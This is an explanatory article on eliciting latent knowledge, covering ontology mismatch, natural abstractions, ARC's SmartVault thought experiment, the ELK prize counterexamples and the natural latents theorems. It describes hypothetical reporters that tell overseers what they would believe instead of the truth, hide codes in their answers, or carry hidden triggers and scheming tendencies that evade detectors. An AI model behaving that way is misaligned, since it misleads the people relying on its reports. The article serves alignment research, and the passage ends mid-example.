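# Translating between an AI model's concepts and human concepts when the two may not match

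## Ontologies, latent variables and the natural abstraction hypothesis

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it has learned about the world, including facts its ordinary output leaves out. This is difficult partly because people ask questions using human concepts, such as a diamond, a theft or a fever, while a model may predict the world well using internal variables that do not obviously match any of those concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth put forward in 2020 and 2021, is the claim that the world has summaries on which a wide range of minds will converge, and that human concepts largely match them. If that is right, translating between a model and a person should be easier, because the model is likely to have learned many of the concepts people use.

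### Ontologies, latent variables and Bayes nets

In AI research, an ontology is the set of concepts or variables an agent uses to describe the world. For example, one physicist could describe a gas in a sealed box by listing the position and velocity of every molecule, six numbers each for roughly 10²³ molecules. Another could give the gas's temperature, volume and amount. The first physicist can work out the temperature, which depends on the molecules' average kinetic energy, but the second cannot work out the positions and velocities, because countless arrangements of molecules share one temperature. Translation between two ontologies may therefore work in only one direction.

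The two physicists see the column of a thermometer or the needle of a gauge, not molecules or temperature. Temperature here is a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly but that explains what it does observe.

A Bayes net is a diagram of such a model. Each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. In a net for the gas, the temperature node has arrows to two thermometers. If the gas is equally likely to be hot or cold and each thermometer is right nine times in ten, the second thermometer has an even chance of reading "hot" before anyone looks. Once the first reads "hot", the probability that the gas is hot rises to 0.9, and the probability that the second thermometer agrees rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if the gas is already known to be hot,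 the second thermometer has a 0.9 chance of reading "hot" whatever the first one reads. The two readings are related only through the latent variable, the temperature, and Wentworth and David Lorell later based their formal definition of a natural latent partly on this property. Working back from the observed nodes to probabilities for the hidden ones is called inference.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report built around an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) assume for the sake of argument that the AI and the human each reason with their own Bayes net. The AI is the predictor, the trained model whose knowledge people want to read. The nodes in its net might be as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room or as low-level as the voltage on a wire. They grant that a real network would reason in a far messier way. But they argue that a method for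 reading a model's knowledge should work on a simple predictor, and they expect messier reasoning to make the task harder, if anything.

Bayes nets also fit human concepts imperfectly. In a dialogue on ontology identification, Daniel C gives the example of "behind". A person can immediately apply the word to two objects they have never encountered, whereas a node in a Bayes net gets its meaning from its links to existing nodes.

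### The ontology identification problem

Ontology identification means finding which parts of a model's ontology correspond to given human concepts. The problem began as a question about goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the ontology in which its programmers wrote that goal, a situation he called an ontological crisis. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, raised the same problem for an imaginary agent that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. An older point from the philosopher W. V. Quine underlies both. His *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) examined theories that agree about every observation but conflict with one another. So even a model's good predictions need not reveal what is going on inside it.

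De Blanc gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms. De Blanc proposed a map φ from the states of the new ontology to those of the old one. If U is the agent's old utility function (a score for each state), then U∘φ scores a new state by translating it into the old ontology and looking up the old score. The map is probabilistic, so one new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. De Blanc looked for a φ, and a companion map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting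 directly in the new model. The two models' predictions about the agent's sensors also had to match after translation.

De Blanc tested this on a toy problem. An agent believed it was in a corridor of four cells and wanted to reach the right end. It could sense only whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learned that the corridor had five cells. In the best of ten runs, the map matched each end to the corresponding end and split the new middle cell almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old interior cells. The agent therefore headed for the right end. The choice of goal helped a good deal, because the agent's sensors identify the right end in both models. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the same map would have assigned full value to the second cell of the new corridor and about half value to the third, and the agent could not have found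 out whether that half was correct by exploring further. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would not scale to large ontologies.

Yudkowsky chose diamond because people can define it precisely, as carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This avoids the difficulty of specifying human values, and he also allowed the agent unlimited computing power. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives two reasons the task is still hard. The programmers may not know what the universe ultimately consists of, and they may not know how the agent's model represents it. The second problem could arise with an agent that considers every computer program that could predict its webcam feed. The program it selects might contain a model of the world in atomic detail, but the programmers would understand only the program's output and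 have no general rule for finding diamonds in the rest.

One could restrict the agent to programs that simulate universes made of classical atoms, where diamonds are easy to count. But our universe is not made of classical atoms, so the simplest remaining hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and supplies the webcam's images. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer.

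A critic in the comments under the Arbital article thought this was an artefact of the example. The critic argued that nobody sensible would write a goal directly into a fixed ontology, and that a system that had learned from experience what a word refers to could keep learning after its model of physics changed. The objection is strong against hand-written goals but weaker against the problem of reading a model's knowledge, where the doubt is whether learning picks out the right referent.

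Quine's work explains why that doubt is hard to remove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he held that almost no sentence can be tested against experience by itself. Evidence bears on a theory as a whole, so theories with different internal structures could fit the same evidence. Quine also defended a related thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, which holds that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers do and yet disagree with each other.

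Paul Christiano, a co-author of the vault report, had already formalized the AI version in his post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The human's model has a set of hidden states S, a probability distribution P over them, a set of possible observations Ω, and a function O from S to Ω that gives the observation for each state. The AI's model has its own S′, P′ and O′. The models share only Ω, so they can agree on the probability of every observation while their hidden states have nothing in common. Wentworth described an extreme case in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, with pure noise in the middle, and still behave optimally.

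The easiest mismatch to picture is one in which humans think about solid bodies and the AI thinks about atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this case useful for building examples but do not expect it to happen. An AI might also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting the course of a society from principles about the spread of ideas without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, where neither description is simply a higher-level or lower-level version of the other. Their evidence in 2021 was that researchers could recognise some of the structure inside large language models, but much of it was unrecognisable.

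### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, broke the hypothesis into three claims, which he named abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system has. A gas shows why this might be true. If it is modelled as balls bouncing in a closed box, any small uncertainty about the balls' positions grows until nobody can predict where any of them is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay predictable because the bouncing conserves them, and the ideal gas law uses little else. Similarly, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict how the gearbox will move. By the time of his 2022 AXRP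 interview, Wentworth had a theorem that, in worlds where things interact only with their neighbours, the only information that stays relevant over long distances is information that the intervening steps conserve almost perfectly. Abstractability is easiest to defend in physics. One commenter on the 2021 post objected that the social sciences have found no such tidy summaries, and that human values look more like what those sciences study than like a gas.

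The convergence claim is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same summaries. The intuition is that information which reaches many distant places is relevant to many things, and so probably to any particular agent's goals. Wentworth regarded this claim as the most mathematical of the three, and he said in 2021 that he was not sure what the theorems should state.

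The third claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. In the interview, Wentworth supported it by pointing out that a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and a learner with no prior leaning towards any of them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right one. This is a convincing argument that babies start with a very short list of candidate concepts. It doesn't show that the list comes from the world, because human babies also have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, and a mind with neither might start with different concepts.

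One of the three claims can hold while another fails. The world might compress well in several different ways, so that different minds settle on different summaries. Or minds might converge while people lag behind them. The same commenter pointed out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that humanity may similarly lack concepts an AI has already found. Wentworth proposed a separate kind of experiment for each claim. Researchers could simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether the information that travels is low-dimensional, then whether it matches concepts that people recognise. For convergence, they could train models in a simulated world whose abstractions they already know, and look for those abstractions inside the models. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review of the agenda by Leon Lang and co-authors, separates the claim that many systems learn similar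 abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what an abstraction is, and evidence for the claim is not automatically evidence for the account.

### A shared concept as a translation target

Suppose someone wants to use a predictor to find out whether the gas in a tank is hotter than 100 degrees. If the predictor has a variable for temperature, translating means finding that variable and reading it. If the predictor tracks individual molecules, a correct translation still exists, but it is a long calculation over an enormous number of variables. Christiano and colleagues expect such calculations to grow as more layers of description separate the predictor's ontology from the human one. If the predictor learned only to forecast what the tank weighs, its internal state may not determine the temperature, in which case there is no answer to extract.

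A shared translation target is a concept that both the model and the human have, so a correct translation exists. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a large share of human concepts would be shared targets, like temperature in the first predictor. Wentworth concluded from this hypothesis that, given the right mathematics, people should be able to look inside neural networks and find representations of natural abstractions.

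Replying to a critic under his 2021 post, Wentworth also argued that the space of natural abstractions is approximately discrete, so no natural abstraction has another arbitrarily close to it. This matters as much for translation as convergence does. If he is right, two people cannot have intuitive notions of snow that differ only minutely, and pointing roughly at the concept is enough to pick it out. That is how one person can learn another's word from a handful of examples. Without discreteness, a translator might have to choose among endless near-copies of "the diamond is in the room", and pointing roughly would not pick out the right one. The claim does not require every mind to have every concept. Wentworth's example is a prehistoric people on an equatorial island who never encounter snow and have no notion of it.

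Reading an AI model's knowledge in human terms raises three questions: whether a correct translation exists, whether training would find it rather than something else that fits the same examples, and what happens where the model and the human share no concept. On the first question, formal arguments can state the conditions under which one agent's concepts can be expressed in another's, and measurements of trained networks can show how closely real systems meet those conditions. Formal arguments also bear on the second question, but the most direct evidence comes from controlled experiments in which researchers know the right answer and check whether their method recovers it from the model. Evidence on the third question comes mainly from teaching studies, in which researchers take a concept from a model and test whether people can learn to use it.

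## The worst-case argument: the vault, the direct translator and the human simulator

Even if a correct translation from a model's concepts into human ones exists, training may produce something else that gives the same answers to the training questions. This danger takes up most of a 2021 report that Christiano and colleagues wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. They wanted a training method that would produce an honest reporter whatever the predictor had learned, and for each method they considered, they described a case in which it could fail.

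### A diamond and a camera

The argument is set in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system's central part is a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video the model rates highest.

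The search optimises what the camera will show. Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video looks just as good. More cameras would help, as would cameras that watch each other. But Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor and because the owner would be in an arms race with the security system itself.

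They proposed using information the predictor already has. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has put a picture of one in front of the lens, something in its internal state must reflect the picture. An owner who could find out whether the diamond was still there could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. So they added a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language.

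The reporter needs training examples with correct answers, and people can supply those only when they can tell what happened. The simplest method is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything from the video and the list of actions and any tampering is obvious. Developers train the reporter on people's answers and hope it will also answer honestly about plans nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues thought this hope was reasonable at first sight, because the predictor already models the situation and the reporter's most natural way to answer may be to put that model into words.

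### Two reporters with the same score

In the test case, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. The human's net might have a node for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space that records what is there. A direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and sets the human's node to the value that covers that point. It fills in the other human nodes in the same way, then answers questions using the nodes a person would consult.

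A human simulator takes only the opening footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer. If a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because the training set contains only situations that people understand. A single labelling mistake would favour the human simulator, which reproduces human errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed perfect labels anyway, since the problem is difficult enough without errors. They argued that nothing in the method rules out the human simulator, though they did not claim that training would produce it. If it did emerge, the search would again favour plans that fool the camera.

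The rest of the report takes the form of a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that the method might produce for it. The breaker wins only with a clear failure, in which the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and its computation contains information showing that the answer is wrong. A quick swap of the diamond for a fake counts. Replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft.

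### Labels from people who know more

One way to favor the direct translator over the human simulator is to get labels from someone who knows more than a person watching the video. In the first proposal, a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

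The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons better than the observer but still uses human concepts. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, so it catches number 9. If the predictor correctly forecast a normal-looking video, its computation must have accounted for the vulnerability, so a reporter with similar computing power can find it too. When the predictor also misses the operator's trick, the direct translator gets the answer wrong as well. The operator's labels therefore contain no example on which the direct translator does better. The two reporters differ later, when a stronger AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human has discovered.

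If missing knowledge is the problem, AI assistants could help people acquire it. Christiano and colleagues considered several existing proposals for training them, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would do science well and describe their results honestly. The operator could then use discoveries that the original human model lacked.

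This approach may require too much computation. ARC wanted a method that needed only a little more computation than training the AI without any safeguards, since otherwise developers would have a strong reason to skip it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than people would need to acquire it by forming and testing hypotheses. For example, ARC suggested that a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. With limited computation, people might never understand everything the predictor has learned, and a reporter that made the best possible inferences from the expanded human model would still miss tampering that relied on what people had not understood.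 This counterexample depends on a guess about how much computation each kind of learning needs, and ARC allowed that somebody might show that groups of people doing science could learn anything gradient descent can.

The last of these proposals, imitative generalization, gives people the benefits of gradient descent directly. It searches over possible changes to the human's own model for the one that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. Ideally, the search would add something like a theory of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, but nothing requires this. The best predictive model may have no node for the diamond, or may keep the node but change its meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted the new model could predict the video very well but be unable to label whether the diamond was in the room.

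Christiano and colleagues did not consider this hopeless. They compared it to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains our own universe. Discovering the simulation's rules from scratch might take civilisation tens of thousands of years, but people who could run the code and watch themselves in it might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once found. Christiano and colleagues still wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, rather than just an expectation that people would recognise it, but they did not have one.

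### Why messy mismatches worried them most

The disappearing diamond is the report's central example of an ontology mismatch. The report describes three kinds of mismatch (deeper physics, higher-level abstractions and messy structure) and treats some as more worrying than others.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a mismatch caused by deeper physics as unlikely in practice and probably one of the easier kinds to deal with. If an AI thinks in terms of atoms or vibrating strings, people can study how these make up familiar objects, and ordinary science may do this more efficiently than gradient descent. A suitable penalty during training would also have a fair chance of picking out the correct translation.

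An AI that forecasts society using only higher-level principles could still predict what individual people would say, so there should be some way to translate its principles into claims about individuals. But training might well produce a reporter that only predicts people's statements, and that reporter could be mistaken for one that translates the AI's principles.

In a messy mismatch, the diamond may not appear at any level of the model's description of the world. The model might mix rules of thumb for reasoning with beliefs about the world, or it might work from a web of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. A correct translation could then have no short description. The authors offered little direct evidence that AI systems would turn out like this. They found it plausible that language models think mostly in familiar concepts, but feared that this optimism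 showed a lack of imagination.

In 2021 they also could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They saw another major difficulty in learned optimisation, where the predictor develops goal-directed reasoning of its own. They were sceptical of research that assumes one difficulty is solved in order to study the other, because they expected the hardest cases to fall between the two.

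### Penalties on the reporter

When the two reporters give the same answers on every training example, training can still favour one based on how it computes them. This is usually done by minimising the sum of the reporter's error on the questions and a penalty for some feature of its computation. Both reporters have zero error here, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator only while it is simpler than the human simulator. The translator may start out simpler, because it needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the translator can keep getting longer as the predictor grows, while the simulator's size depends on the human's model and stays fixed. If the predictor describes a room in terms of fields, the translator has to get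 from fields to atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it can count the people. Past some point the translation is longer than the simulation, even if the reporter only has to answer one narrow type of question.

Penalizing computation time gives the direct translator a better chance, because it can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is happening, while the human simulator has to do its own inference in the human's model. This advantage may grow as predictors become more powerful. The counterexample is a training set whose questions require only easy inferences from the human simulator. The simulator's computation time is then roughly constant, and a direct translator that has to combine information from, say, 10¹³ nodes is slower. Adding extremely hard puzzles to the training set, such as decrypting a message, does not necessarily help, because the predictor can't solve them either.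 Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would make the direct translator faster.

A related idea penalises the reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that relies on it looks suspicious. The penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the variables the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work. Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips in view of the camera. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip before it can tell what a person will believe.

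A thief might instead tamper with the camera first, so that it will always show the diamond, and steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be in the room or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty favours a reporter that will give the wrong answer when the diamond is gone.

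*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, for instance on whether its 38th node equals its 187th, and would produce gibberish with most others. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way, so its penalty would be larger. But it could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the expected predictor, checking a few details at random, and giving nonsense answers if they did not match. This adds little complexity when the predictor is large but simple to describe, like a model of countless atoms that all obey the same laws.

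The other penalty compares answers across situations. If two worlds are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one of them, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably simulating a human. But a bad reporter might learn to give answers that look consistent under whatever checks people can apply, possibly with less computation than honest translation would take. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its argument for this as far from conclusive. It still treats several of the penalties as promising, especially in combination, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

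### The prize and the random seed

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose solutions. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prize-winning proposals dealt with every counterexample ARC had already listed, but they did not necessarily solve the problem, and the post gives a counterexample for each of the main families of submissions.

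One family of proposals started from two worlds that produce identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, but a direct translator does not. Several entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or respond more strongly to changes in the predictor's internal state.

A reporter can earn this reward without translating anything. Suppose a person who saw the video would think the diamond was 95% likely to be safe and 5% likely to be stolen. The reporter computes these probabilities, then chooses one of the two stories at random, using the predictor's internal state as the seed (the number that determines a computer's random-looking choices). Its answers now depend on the internal state and may differ between the two worlds with identical video, but the difference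 has nothing to do with the diamond. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, it still does with the random choice added. Showing that a reporter's answers depend on the predictor's internal state is therefore not enough to show that they are translations of it.

Other entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI, such as by helping that AI guess the predictor's internal state. Random stories would help a second AI with limited computing power very little. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of wording, or in its answers to questions people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Better rules would block those crude codes. To defeat the improved proposals, ARC had to assume that a reporter could efficiently hide information in its choice among complete, consistent stories. ARC called this a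 substantive extra assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that made it necessary.

Another group relied on gradual training. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and require each new reporter to differ only slightly from the one before. The idea was that if the first reporter was honest, staying honest would always be the smaller change. The Alignment Research Center noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. Its counterexample is a predictor that at some stage begins to mix in a fundamentally different way of forecasting. Even if the new method plays only a small part at first, an honest reporter immediately needs a complete translation for it, and using a human simulator for that part may be a smaller change. The reporter would then answer honestly or not depending on how the predictor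 represents the relevant facts.

### What a counterexample can show

Under the worst-case rule, a method must not fail in any logically and physically possible case, however unlikely. A counterexample therefore shows that a method comes with no guarantee, but not that it fails on a real model or how often it would. The baseline method of training on easy questions might work well on every system anyone builds, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that many people who are optimistic about alignment expect roughly that. Passing the test would not prove that a method always works, since it would mean only that determined people had failed to think of a counterexample.

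Nearly all the counterexamples to penalties and prize proposals assume that simulating a human is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state. This is plausible for an enormous predictor with strange internal variables but much less plausible for one that has a variable for the diamond, so shared concepts could matter a lot here. The report does not measure the complexity or speed of either process in a trained model. Its argument is best read as a list of conditions under which each method would fail, which researchers can then look for in real systems.

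Christiano and colleagues set such a strict standard for two practical reasons. They feared that a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They could also test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. Both reasons are sound, but a worst-case standard treats a method that fails in one in a million plausible worlds the same as one that fails in half of them, and a developer choosing between imperfect methods needs to know the difference.

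### ARC's research since 2022

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved from training reporters to looking for mathematical explanations of how a network produces its outputs, which it hopes to use to predict the network's behaviour. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes two uses for such explanations. One is estimating the probability of rare outputs. The other is mechanism distinction, which means telling apart different internal causes of the same output. In the vault, it would distinguish a video that shows a diamond because the diamond is there from one that shows it because the camera is filming a picture.

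Rare outputs matter because a model could behave well in every test and still fail disastrously under unusual conditions. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tested estimation methods on small language models with one to four layers. The method that grew out of ARC's explanations beat simple random sampling but did no better than methods that search for inputs triggering the rare output.

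In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made beating random sampling its main goal. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so random sampling would need around 10¹⁸ trials to find one such case. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million trials in total. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network architecture, some method can use an explanation of the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same running time.

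An algorithm would read these explanations, so they could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. This avoids much of the translation problem, since nobody needs to match the network's variables to "diamond" or "robber". But the plan still needs a detector that decides which outputs are catastrophic, and ARC concedes that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The person watching the vault's video could be fooled in the same way.

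Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons, is the part of ARC's programme closest to the 2021 report. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an undated Alignment Research Center post that covers work up to 2026, gives one researcher's personal view of how this is going. He writes that nobody has managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly on the back burner. He also calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda, and includes in it the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good.

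Progress on the estimation problem has been more concrete. According to the same post, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling. ARC has also launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, to improve on its methods. But networks with random weights are untrained, and in 2025 ARC had only partial results even for two-layer networks with one trained layer.

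*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also points out that an explanation of limited length has to leave things out, and that a hidden tendency to scheme may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training. The critic saw no reason why the explanation would include that tendency rather than any of countless other irrelevant details. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied that its answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, but conceded that they might be no more comforting.

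Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a large language model, and he thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding such an explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts this at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

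## Theorems on when one agent's concepts can be expressed in another's

ARC's counterexamples are hardest to answer when a predictor's internal variables have no obvious relation to human concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell looked for cases where a person could still be sure of finding a concept in the predictor's model without knowing how that model works. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves an exact condition for this.

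### Alice, Bob and two observables

Alice and Bob each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models contain the observables X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements from two places or two moments. Each model also has its own latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Alice does not know what Bob's latent is, but she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew Λᴮ could work out Λᴬ. When people try to read an AI model's knowledge, Alice is the person and Bob is the AI.

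Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Finally, each agent's latent must satisfy mediation, which means that the two observables are independent once the latent is known:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

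The other condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant if either observable is enough to work it out, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent a "redund" if each part of the data is enough to determine it. Their example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. A natural latent is a redund that also leaves the parts independent of one another once it is known. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent over two well-separated chunks, because measuring either chunk reveals it and the chunks' molecules are otherwise almost unrelated.

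They prove that Alice has her guarantee, whatever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂.

### Why a mediator determines a redund

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. An earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, compares Bob's latent to a pipe between X₁ and X₂ that carries all the information they share. Each observable contains Alice's latent in full, so the pipe must carry it too.

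In the exact version, X₁ and X₂ are independent when Bob's latent is fixed at any value, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always have the same value. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has a single possible value for each value of Bob's, so hers is a function of his.

For the converse, suppose Alice's guarantee holds for every possible Bob. One possible Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Another Bob uses X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

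The Bob who uses X₁ has only memorised what he saw and has no concept in the ordinary sense, but the converse depends on including him. If Alice knew more about Bob, for instance that his latent had to be compact, she might be able to guarantee a translation for concepts that are not natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim that their conditions are the most general only "absent further constraints".

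The guarantee covers translation in only one direction, just as a gas's temperature can be calculated from the motion of its molecules but not the reverse. If both latents are natural, however, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in how they label the same information.

It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest redund, since it contains every other redund. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could explain why different minds would converge. A system that predicts one observable from another through a narrow channel benefits from keeping the smallest sufficient summary, and a system that must work when some inputs are missing benefits from tracking the information that every input carries. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved it.

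The theorem also applies to scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory has latents that explain every link between those parts, then any natural latent in the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. A physicist could in principle check whether a latent in the old theory is natural before anyone has invented the new theory. That would resolve part of the ontological crisis that de Blanc described, at least for goals that refer to natural latents.

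### Approximate latents and 2,000 coin flips

Real latents rarely meet either condition exactly, so the theorem needs a version that tolerates error. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors using entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a flip whose result is already known has none. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that may remain after someone sees only one of the observables. The mediation error, ε_med, is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other after someone learns Bob's latent. The uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

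H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove this using diagrams of Bayes nets, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof from standard inequalities about entropy. Roughly, someone who knows Bob's latent and then sees X₁ has at most ε_red of uncertainty left about Alice's latent. X₁ removed the rest of the uncertainty they started with. That amount is small because X₂ almost determines Alice's latent. It is at most the information X₁ gives about X₂ once Bob's latent is known, which is bounded by ε_med, plus the ε_red of uncertainty that X₂ leaves about Alice's latent.

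In the earlier example of two thermometers, each right nine times in ten, the temperature mediates between the readings perfectly. But one reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, out of a possible one bit. This redundancy error makes the bound 0.94 bits, so the guarantee is almost useless. If each thermometer were right 999 times in 1,000, the redundancy error would be 0.011 bits and the bound 0.023, so whether temperature is a natural latent depends on the instruments as well as on the gas.

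The paper gives an example in which Carol has a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, the coin's bias is the mediator, and the median of the first batch is the redund. The mediation error is zero because the batches are independent given the bias.

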